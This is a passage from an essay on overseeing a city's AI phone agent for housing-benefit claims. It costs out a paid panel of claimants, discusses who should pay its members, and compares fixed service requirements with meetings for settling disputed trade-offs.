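- $20,000 for a facilitator and a technical adviser.

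The total of $35,000 is 70 per cent of what Riverside pays for Rivy each year, which would be hard to justify for one small system. Five years of the same panel would cost well under 1 per cent of the British benefits contract. A city could also spread the cost by having one panel review seven systems a year, at $5,000 each, although the members would have less time for each system and might know little about some of them. Several cities that buy the same agent could share a panel, which would also help to bring together claimants who are scattered and don't know one another.

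The organisation that wants the system should pay members for taking part, since participation is part of the cost of deploying it. Gilman recommends a separate line for participation in every project's budget. If the supplier paid members directly, they might worry about losing the work by objecting, so the money should go through the city or an independent office. The city would also have to make sure the payments didn't reduce members' own housing benefit.

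A list of requirements can replace meetings when people already know what a group needs, agree that the group should have it, and can test whether it does. For example, from 1 January 2027, Californians will have the right to speak to a human customer service agent within 15 minutes of asking, or at a time scheduled within one business day, according to Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). A city could adopt the same standard for all its phone lines without asking a new panel to justify it for each one. Testing with different languages and speech impairments could also become routine, much as a complete streets policy makes pedestrian access part of ordinary repairs.

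People still need to meet when they disagree about what the system is for or which risks are worth taking. A list can't settle whether 10,000 fewer unanswered calls justify 3,300 more wrong answers. People who use the service also need to revise the list occasionally, or it may never include the caller whose partner is listening in.
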